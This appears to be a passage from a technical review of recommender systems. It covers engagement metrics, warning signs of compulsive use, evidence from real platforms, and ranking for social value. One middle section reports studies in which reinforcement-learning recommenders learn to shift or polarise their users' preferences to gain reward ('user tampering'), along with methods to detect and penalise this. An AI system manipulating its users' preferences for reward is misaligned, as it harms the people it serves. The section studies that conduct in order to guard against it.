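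Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated what shoppers would lose if the retailer could see only the last seven days of their browsing. In their model, consumer welfare fell from \$25 to \$18. Kaye estimates in slides on hotel bookings that personalisation benefits consumers, as long as prices stay the same. All of these comparisons are with a less personalised ranking, so they show that predicting behaviour helps people find things, but they don't test what happens when a platform that already predicts well pushes engagement further.

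There are also arguments for relying on engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Surveys get few answers, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants or describe the person they would like to be. It is also not obvious that what people want on reflection should always take priority over what they choose in the moment. Someone who watches gossip videos after a hard day may not be making a mistake, even if they would not be proud to report it in a survey.

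Retention has another advantage over clicks and watch time. In the model of two selves, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a platform that wastes people's time loses them. In the earlier example with quality fixed, suppose the value of people's alternatives, $W$, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. When $p$ is 0, everybody visits and consumes 10 items. When $p$ is 0.8, those who visit consume 14 items, but only 57 per cent still visit, so total viewing falls by a fifth. A platform will see this fall if it counts everyone, including those who have left.

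There is some evidence that satisfaction and retention go together. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. A company that optimises retention over the long term may therefore serve its users quite well, even without any special concern for them.

### Habit also brings people back

The argument for retention depends on the model's assumption that the reflective self makes a fresh and free decision each time. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the model leaves out a central feature of addiction, which is that past consumption changes how people feel later, both when they consume and when they don't.

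In the example, with quality fixed and $p$ at 0.8, a visit is worth 1 more to the user than the alternative. Suppose months of heavy use then make the alternative less attractive, perhaps because the user has dropped a hobby or their friends now make all their plans in the app. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.8, the net benefit of a visit rises from 1 to 3.8. The user comes back more reliably and retention improves, even though the visit is no better than before and the rest of the user's day is worse.

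A retention metric also counts visits that involve no such decision, as when a person opens an app out of habit while waiting for a lift, or because a friend has sent them a video. Kleinberg and colleagues model visits from shared links as ones that the reflective self has no chance to refuse.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to give up social media. Participants did not seem less happy without it, and some seemed happier. If people returned only because they benefited, they should have been worse off after stopping, so these results are evidence against treating every return visit as proof of a benefit. The results are averages, though, and many individuals may have lost something.

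Tracking retention instead of clicks should therefore detect clickbait, but it is much less likely to detect a product that people use every day and would rather use less.

### Warning signs

A reviewer can look for the following signs in data that most large platforms have or could collect. Several come from Kleinberg and colleagues. Each has an innocent explanation that the reviewer should rule out first.

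| What to compare | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement and survey scores across past online tests | Changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores | Different kinds of people answered in the two groups |
| Satisfaction after short and long sessions | Satisfaction rises with session length at first, then falls | People have long sessions on bad days |
| Time people want to spend and time they do spend | The gap grows | People understate how much time they want to spend |
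| Session length and number of visitors | Sessions get longer while fewer people visit | Occasional users left for some unrelated reason |
| Behaviour at suggested breaks | Many people leave at once, or more people switch break reminders on | The app has made the reminders easier to find |
| Effect of autoplay on different kinds of content | Viewing of one kind rises far more than the rest | That content comes in episodes |
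| How visits begin | More start from notifications or shared links, and fewer from people opening the app unprompted | Friends are sharing more |
| Sales and what follows them | Sales rise, but so do returns, and repeat purchases fall | The shop has started selling more clothes, which people often send back |

In the model, the second comparison indicates whether $p$ or $q$ is higher. If $p$ is higher, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer, because very long sessions are mostly due to the impulsive self. If $q$ is higher, satisfaction must eventually rise. The third comparison gives a rough measure of moreishness. If a user wanted 10 items but consumed 14, setting $p/(1-p)$ equal to the 4 unwanted items gives $p = 0.8$.

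However, unwanted time is a poor target because it would be zero if nobody used the app. In the example where tempting content was also better, users did best at a $p$ of 0.5, with one unwanted item in every 11. The reviewer should look for a gap that grows as the platform optimises.

Each check is worth repeating separately for different kinds of content and users. At Twitter, the score was slightly positive for tweets overall but more strongly negative for political tweets. Surveys of current users miss everyone who has quit, so a platform should ask some of those people why they left.

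If several signs point the same way, the platform can run an online test that gives less weight to engagement for some users. If their sessions get shorter, but just as many of them still open the app unprompted and their survey scores hold up or improve, the lost minutes were probably time they did not want to spend there.

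## Checking whether a recommender changes its users' preferences

Users' tastes can change while a recommender learns them, and the recommender may be the cause. The checks so far have all assumed that tastes stay the same. The risk is greatest with reinforcement learning, because a system that collects rewards over many visits gets more reward if its users become easier to satisfy or predict. The reward therefore favors changing users in these ways, even if nobody intended it to.

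### How a reward can favour changing people

Suppose a news app shows one item per visit, either a report or a rant, and earns 1 for each click. Its readers are either casual or partisan:

| Reader | Chance of clicking on a report | Chance of clicking on a rant |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Partisan | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each rant has a 10 per cent chance of turning a casual reader into a partisan, and partisans never change back.

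A per-visit ranker shows casual readers reports, because 0.5 beats 0.3, and they stay casual. A reinforcement learner also counts later visits, with a discount factor $\gamma$. Always showing reports is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Always showing rants is worth $V$, where

$$V = 0.3 + \gamma\left(0.1 \times \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma} + 0.9\,V\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, reports are worth 5.0 and rants 5.8, so the learner will show rants to people who don't much like them. It will do this whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.83.

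Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for one-way changes that the system can make with certainty. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

A per-visit ranker can also change people. If a casual reader's chance of clicking on a rant were 0.55 instead of 0.3, the ranker would show rants because they would get the most clicks on the current visit. After ten visits, 65 per cent of casual readers would have become partisans. But this change is a side effect. If rants stopped changing people, the ranker would still show the same items, whereas the reinforcement learner in the original example would go back to reports.

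*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses this difference to define "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if it would recommend something else in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

### A simulated learner that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a reinforcement learner to make 30 political recommendations in a row to simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each item came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on the others. They also assumed that seeing the other side's content makes people more partisan, so each right-wing item raised a left-wing user's later chance of clicking on left-wing items, up to a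 maximum of 75 per cent.

Thirty left-wing items would get 12 clicks from this user on average. If showing ten right-wing items first were enough to reach the maximum, those ten would get only one click, but the next 20 left-wing items would get 15, for a total of 16.

The trained policy did something very similar. It used about the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing items, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated users who were not in its training data the same way. It showed the centrist user, whose opinions it could not change, items that matched their initial preferences.

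A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks as the polarising one. It picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then kept to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising policy when a safer one would have earned nearly as many clicks. The result could also mean that a company would lose little by ruling out the polarising policy. But the crude policy showed some opposing content by chance, so part of its success may have come from polarisation.

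### When per-visit learners look ahead anyway

Rewarding a learner only for the current visit can fail to stop it from changing its users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For a recommender, this includes changes in what users like and in which users stay.

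One test is a simple game in which the learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses it half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round, so a learner that maximizes only its current-round score should always defect.

Ordinary learners defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and many of the learners cooperated. Even without this step, a Q-learner that gave no weight to the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last choice, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included points earned by its earlier cooperation.

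A platform can do much the same by hand. Suppose its engineers build several per-visit rankers, compare their retention after three months and copy the one with the highest retention. This process selects for longer-term effects on users, even though each ranker optimizes only for the current visit.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where each recommendation made users more interested in its topic, and where users who disliked what they saw came less often, so any recommender would cause some shift. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, however, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a weak prototype may look safe even if a stronger version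 would not be.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that a learner rarely benefits from its own earlier influence. It mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Estimating and penalising a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it. The method needs a log of the lists users saw and the items they picked:

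1. Assume a formula that links preferences to choices. Each user has a list of numbers $u$ and each item a matching list $x$, as in matrix factorisation. The chance of picking an item from a list is proportional to $e^{\beta x^\top u}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more predictable choices.
2. Train a network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences, so the network learns from choices. An estimate is good if the formula turns it into an accurate prediction of what the user picked.
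3. Simulate the new recommender. It makes a list, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the program draws a choice at random from the resulting probabilities. Add that choice to the history, repeat, and average over many runs.
4. Pick baselines. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences a user started with, $u_0$, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender.
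5. Value each chosen item by the user's new preferences and again by the baseline ones. The size of the shift is
$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{base}}\right].$$
6. Subtract a multiple of each shift from the reward, and train the recommender on the simulated users.

(The pseudocode in the article's appendix adds the shift instead of subtracting it, which would reward the recommender for changing people.)

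If the multiple is one third for both baselines, the new reward is the average of three values: the item's value by present preferences, by starting preferences and by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Here is an invented example:

| Judged by | Reality show | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Starting preferences | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
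| Total | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Ranking by present preferences alone picks the reality show, and the penalised reward picks the documentary.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who drift towards whatever they expect to see more of. They made users more predictable with some preferences than with others, which gave a long-term learner a reason to move them. These are the average scores over a session:

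| Judged by | Per-visit ranker | Reinforcement learner | Penalised per-visit ranker | Penalised reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary reinforcement learner got the most engagement, but its users would have found the recommended items worthless by their starting preferences. The per-visit ranker also changed users' preferences, though less. The penalty largely stopped the reinforcement learner from changing them. It also reduced engagement by 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

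These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the recommenders were trained on the network's simulations instead, the three scores added up to 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The network's estimates were 15.2 and 7.2, which ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

On a real platform, the assumed choice formula may be wrong, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. A bigger limitation of all three simulation studies is that their users' preferences changed only because the researchers programmed them to. The studies are good evidence that a learner will use the effect of recommendations on preferences if that effect exists. Data from real people are needed to establish whether it exists and how strong it is.

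### Evidence from real platforms

The clearest evidence that a deployed feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before.

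| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

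All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but switching off had no statistically significant effects. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identity.

The experiment shows that X's feed influenced some people. It doesn't show user tampering, because nobody tested whether the feed would have shown different posts if opinions couldn't change. Opinions shifted towards the conservative content that the algorithm promoted, so the shift could easily be a side effect. The positive result also comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users.

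Other experiments found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues report that a large study during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which showing people fewer reshared posts also had no effect on polarised opinions.

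These results are evidence against large, quick effects on political attitudes, but they can't rule out earlier effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the algorithm may have shaped which accounts people follow, and a temporary change to the feed doesn't undo that. A chronological feed also includes posts that other people found through recommendations and passed on. The results from X fit the first explanation, since people who had started following conservative activists because of the algorithm kept following them after it was turned off.

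All of this concerns politics. Tastes in music, films or clothes may move more easily, since people usually have less at stake in them.

### Which changes are legitimate?

A music service that teaches someone to love jazz has changed their preferences, and so has a course that makes a student care about statistics. Few people would want a recommender to prevent this. A test for harmful change therefore needs a standard for which changes are acceptable, and the three obvious candidates disagree:

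| Case | Prior preferences | Natural drift | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A casual reader becomes a partisan and is glad | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| A listener who disliked jazz learns to love it and is glad | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| A would-be poet becomes one and hates it | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The reader and the listener get the same verdicts, although most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with an example in which an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The same influence can seem desirable if the story is changed but the mathematics is not.

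A recommender judged by its users' prior preferences, meaning what they wanted at the start, gets no credit for making them easier to please. But this standard treats the starting point as correct. If a user was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and pull him back if he began to change his mind. The standard also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to write poetry, though he would dislike a poet's life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, even though he was unhappy every day.

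The natural drift standard allows people's preferences to change as they would have without the recommender. This lets preferences develop, but natural changes aren't always good. A teenager's friends might have been a worse influence than the app. The standard also rules out improvements that only the system could bring about, such as those an educational app is designed to produce. "Without the recommender" is hard to define, too. Random lists, a chronological feed and no app at all would each give a different baseline, and people who give up one app may spend the time on another with its own recommender.

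Later endorsement means asking people afterwards whether they are glad their preferences changed. They know more by then, and this is how we usually justify education. But a recommender that changes people's preferences also changes how they judge the result. Someone who has become a conspiracy theorist, for example, will sincerely approve of the change. Training a system on this approval gives it a stronger incentive to manipulate people than training it on their enjoyment at each moment, because objections they had before the change no longer count.

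Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule: the system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would think the result at least as good as having no system. Often the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

A reviewer can find the worrying cases without settling the philosophical question. A change that users wanted beforehand and still approve of afterwards is rarely a problem, but one they would have refused beforehand and approve of only afterwards needs a closer look at how it came about. The jazz lover heard the music and could have skipped it, whereas the simulated recommender showed left-wing users right-wing articles because these would make them angrier, without telling them why.

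### What a reviewer can do

The best single check is a holdout group that uses a chronological feed or another simple ranking. It should consist of new users, because the results from X suggest that switching existing users back is too late to undo any change. Platforms can do this on a large scale. Twitter randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), although that study measured which posts people saw, not what they came to like.

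To detect a change in taste, the reviewer should wait some months, then show both groups the same varied list and compare what they pick. Google did something similar to measure ad blindness, returning both groups to the same ads. Clicks in the two original feeds would not reveal the change, because people can click only on what they see. If 30 per cent of the holdout group picks a rant, detecting a rise to 32 per cent takes about 8,400 users in each group. Asking people at sign-up what they want to see more of, and asking again later, adds evidence about what they preferred before and what they endorse afterwards.

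The average opinion can stay almost the same when users' opinions shift in opposite directions. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, left-wing users moved left and right-wing users moved right, so the average would hardly have changed. The reviewer should compare groups with different starting views. The reviewer should also count users who stop using the recommender, because if everyone with moderate tastes quits, the data looks the same as if their tastes had changed.

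A third group of users, served by a per-visit ranker, helps to distinguish preference changes that the long-term learner is rewarded for from those that are side effects of recommendation. If the long-term learner shifts users' preferences much further from the holdout group's than the per-visit ranker does, the shift may be increasing its reward.

Interest diversity is easier to track. If a user spends a share $p_k$ of their choices on topic $k$, the effective number of topics is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$. Someone who divides their choices 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four topics has 3.3 effective topics, while someone who divides them 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent has 1.5. Some narrowing is harmless because people find out what they like, so the reviewer should compare it with the narrowing in the holdout group. A model-based estimate in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by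 separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that without algorithmic curation, users' engagement spreads more evenly over the accounts they follow. The reviewer should also measure the distance from the user's original mix, because interests can change while diversity stays the same. For example, a user who goes from 70 per cent science and 30 per cent gossip to the reverse has 1.7 effective topics both times.

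Shortening the horizon removes some incentives. In the news app, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.8 makes reports the better choice again. In the earlier example of items X and Y, 0.8 would still narrowly favour the item that brings more people back, but a real platform can't count on finding a value that works in both cases. A short horizon can also make things worse, because only a learner that looks ahead can account for the trust lost through clickbait. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object similarly to training chatbots on immediate satisfaction, which doesn't reflect a slow loss of users' own skills.

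Before choosing a horizon, the team can train the same model with a short one and a long one, then read through the items that only the long-horizon version favours. Beginners' lessons and first episodes have an obvious reason to be there, unlike items that users rarely click on and whose only effect is to change what users click on later.

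## Ranking for social value: field experiments and their costs

A platform can try to reduce polarisation by ranking posts partly by something that may contribute to it, such as hostility, and checking whether people's attitudes change. Researchers have tried this with thousands of users of X, Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky. Where attitudes towards the other party changed, they moved by no more than about three points on a 100-point scale.

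### Putting a social score into the ranking

The score usually comes from a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise some quality in text, or from a language model that follows written instructions. All three families of methods can use it. Let $h_i$ be the hostility of post $i$, from 0 to 1. A re-ranker can subtract it from the engagement score:

$$s_{u,i} = \hat r_{u,i} - w\,h_i.$$

With Twitter's 2023 weights, the political jibe in the earlier example scored 0.786 and the holiday photo 0.368. If a classifier gives the jibe a hostility score of 0.9 and the photo 0, the photo ranks above the jibe once $w$ exceeds 0.46.

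An in-objective method could weight each logged like by $1-h_i$, so a like on the jibe would count a tenth as much in training. A reinforcement learner could subtract $w\,h_i$ from its reward. Rewarding the learner for lower measured polarisation would be riskier, because changing users' political attitudes would then be its goal and not just a side effect.

Nearly all the published field experiments use re-ranking, because outsiders can't retrain a platform's models. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, describes a browser extension that participants install, which intercepts the posts a platform sends, has them rescored, and displays them in the new order. The extension works on a platform's website but not in its phone app.

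### Bridging-based ranking

A hostility score depends on somebody's definition of hostility. Bridging-based ranking relies on people's approval instead, and favours items that groups who usually disagree both like. The simplest version in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \min_g a_g(i),$$

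where $a_g(i)$ is the share of group $g$ that approves of item $i$. Here are three invented posts and two groups of equal size:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Explanation of a tax bill | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Story about flood volunteers | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |

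Ranking by average approval puts the attack first and the volunteers last, while ranking by minimum approval reverses the order. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses a similar example and warns that the example oversimplifies both kinds of ranking.

Community Notes, the system X uses to attach readers' corrections to posts, does not need fixed groups. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, describes how it learns people's viewpoints from their ratings by matrix factorisation. In a simple form, the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is

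$$\hat r_{u,n} = \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_u$ is the rater's generosity, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, $b_n$, is the approval that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and the system looks for notes where it is high.

Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing users rate two notes, one partisan and one plain. The partisan note gets approval from 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, and the plain one from 65 and 60 per cent. The partisan note has more approval overall, by 74 to 64 per cent, but the plain note leads by 62.5 to 50 per cent when the two viewpoints count equally. This simplified method still averages the two sides, though, so it would rank the attack in the table above the story about volunteers.

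Both methods depend on finding the right divide between users. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that comparing what people post may separate them by topic, while comparing their behaviour may separate them by place or language. For example, a post that both gardeners and football fans like may not bridge a political divide.

### Chronological feeds

Chronological order, the easiest alternative to engagement ranking, needs no score. In the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, it reduced use of the platforms but didn't reduce polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a companion experiment, which showed people less content from like-minded sources, didn't change political attitudes either.

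The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues also left feelings about the two parties unchanged. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching them the other way lowered it by a statistically insignificant 0.06. Well-being did not change significantly in either case.

A chronological feed changes what people see. On X, 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed came from news organisations, compared with 11 per cent in the algorithmic feed. But hostility doesn't affect the order of posts in a chronological feed, and whoever posts most often gets the most space. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, so the null results from chronological feeds don't show that the content of a feed is harmless.

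### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, targeted the hostile posts themselves. Affective polarisation means dislike of the other party and its supporters, rather than disagreement about policy. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details.

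A language model checked every political post in participants' X feeds for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About 11 per cent of the posts people saw at the start met this standard.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. After three days with the normal feed, they had seven days in one of two experiments, each with its own control group:

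| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts moved up (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

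All the survey answers except these follow-up ratings came from short questions among the posts, and every scale ran from 0 to 100. The follow-up results on warmth are only just significant, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. Reassuringly, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, and Democrats and Republicans responded alike.

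Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison conveys the size of the change but doesn't mean the experiment undid three years of polarisation. The last survey came one day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. It is unknown how long the extra warmth lasted.

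The preprint found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. But the published version reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A one-week experiment with a few hundred people per group is a weak test of the effect on engagement, which platforms measure with millions of users.

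### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries, plus two algorithms of their own choosing, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American users. Each algorithm had about 1,300 to 1,450 users, and the control group had 2,729.

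| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
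| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings | −0.044 |

Together the five algorithms lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated user ended up less polarised than about 51 per cent of the control group. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure covered only feelings about the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmly towards their own.

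The result could be due to chance, because the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass the 5 per cent significance test, as this one did. On the other hand, all five estimates were in the same direction, and trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. There was no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

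Diverse Approval was the most direct test of bridging. A language model rated each candidate post from 1 to 5, once as an average Democrat and once as an average Republican, and the algorithm favoured posts whose lower rating was high. Its estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the effects of the other algorithms, so there is still little field evidence that this form of bridging reduces polarisation.

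Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing engagement. The rise on X is some evidence for this, but the extension measured only computer use, so time on X may have fallen on phones.

An index of users' experiences, such as making meaningful connections and seeing things that affected them badly, also worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both put posts from accounts that people didn't follow into their feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other party may be depressing, or that the algorithms needed testing with users first.

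The final survey took place in January 2025, after more than three months of treatment for most people, so the effect was probably not just due to novelty. But the algorithms were still running, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last after a return to the normal feed.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm, because it would also cover phones, and less polarised users would share less polarising material. Politicians and journalists might also change what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect on supply helps to explain the mixed results of short experiments. The effect could improve or worsen what people post. After Facebook's 2018 change, political parties reported posting more negative material.

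### Turning down the loudest accounts

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test a complete ranking there without a browser extension. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the small number of accounts that post the most extreme material.

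According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed showed roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Users of the engagement feed also came to believe that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

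The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two feeds, so it had no clear advantage even in the engagement it was meant to increase. But Bluesky's users lean left, and they had already chosen a platform that doesn't impose an engagement feed. The university's summary reports what people saw and what they believed about others, but not whether their own dislike of the other party changed or what happened after the eight weeks.

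Showing people less charged content can still leave them with a wrong idea of how common it is. In four studies with 7,295 participants and a simulated social network, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking made people overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. A bridging algorithm reduced such posts but made people underestimate how common some of them were. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports another experiment in which a bridging algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and a different algorithm made their factual judgments more accurate.

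### Simulated and measured gains

Simulations can follow effects that these experiments miss, such as those on creators and friends. In Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, users are influenced by their friends and by recommended creators, and creators drift towards the opinions of their audience. On one topic, with opinions from −1 to 1, a simplified version of the rule for a user's next opinion is

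$$u_{t+1} = \lambda u_0 + (1-\lambda)\left[(1-b)\,\bar u_t + b\,c_t\right].$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's initial opinion, $\lambda$ is their stubbornness, $\bar u_t$ is the average opinion of the user and their friends, $c_t$ is the creator's opinion, and $b$ is the influence of recommendations.

A recommender that always serves the closest match makes creators form clusters. The proposed recommender also considers people within $d$ steps of the user in the social network. A larger $d$ produces fewer clusters but lowers satisfaction.

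The size of any benefit depends on $b$. Suppose a user and their friends start at 0.2 and the friends move with the user, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the system keeps recommending a creator at 0.8. The user's opinion settles at 0.37 if $b$ is 0.4, and at 0.21 if $b$ is 0.02. The small effects in the field experiments are a reason to doubt simulations with a large $b$, at least for feelings about political parties over a few months.

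The model also defines satisfaction as closeness between the user's opinion and the creator's, so recommending anything but the closest match immediately lowers satisfaction by definition. But real users of the diversified Bluesky feed enjoyed the platform more, and time on X rose in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Whether ranking for social value reduces engagement has to be measured on each platform.

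### Who chooses the values?

The eight features in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues include calls for political violence, which few people would object to a platform demoting. But they also include opposition to bipartisanship and "biased evaluation of politicized facts", and someone has to decide what an unbiased evaluation would be. A platform can't easily drop these two features to avoid the argument, because in an exploratory analysis they were among the three whose presence in people's feeds best predicted colder feelings towards the other party.

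Warmth is also a debatable goal, since people can have good reasons to dislike a party. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little evidence that affective polarisation leads to support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their own experiment reduced affective polarisation without changing support for violence. They reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it.

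*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends bridging as neutral between viewpoints, since ordinary users vote and neither the platform nor the government openly decides what is good. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden attitudes. But whoever chooses the groups, or the method for finding them, still has a lot of power. If 80 per cent of a minority and 15 per cent of the majority endorse a complaint about discrimination, it scores only 15 per cent under the minimum rule, however accurate it is.

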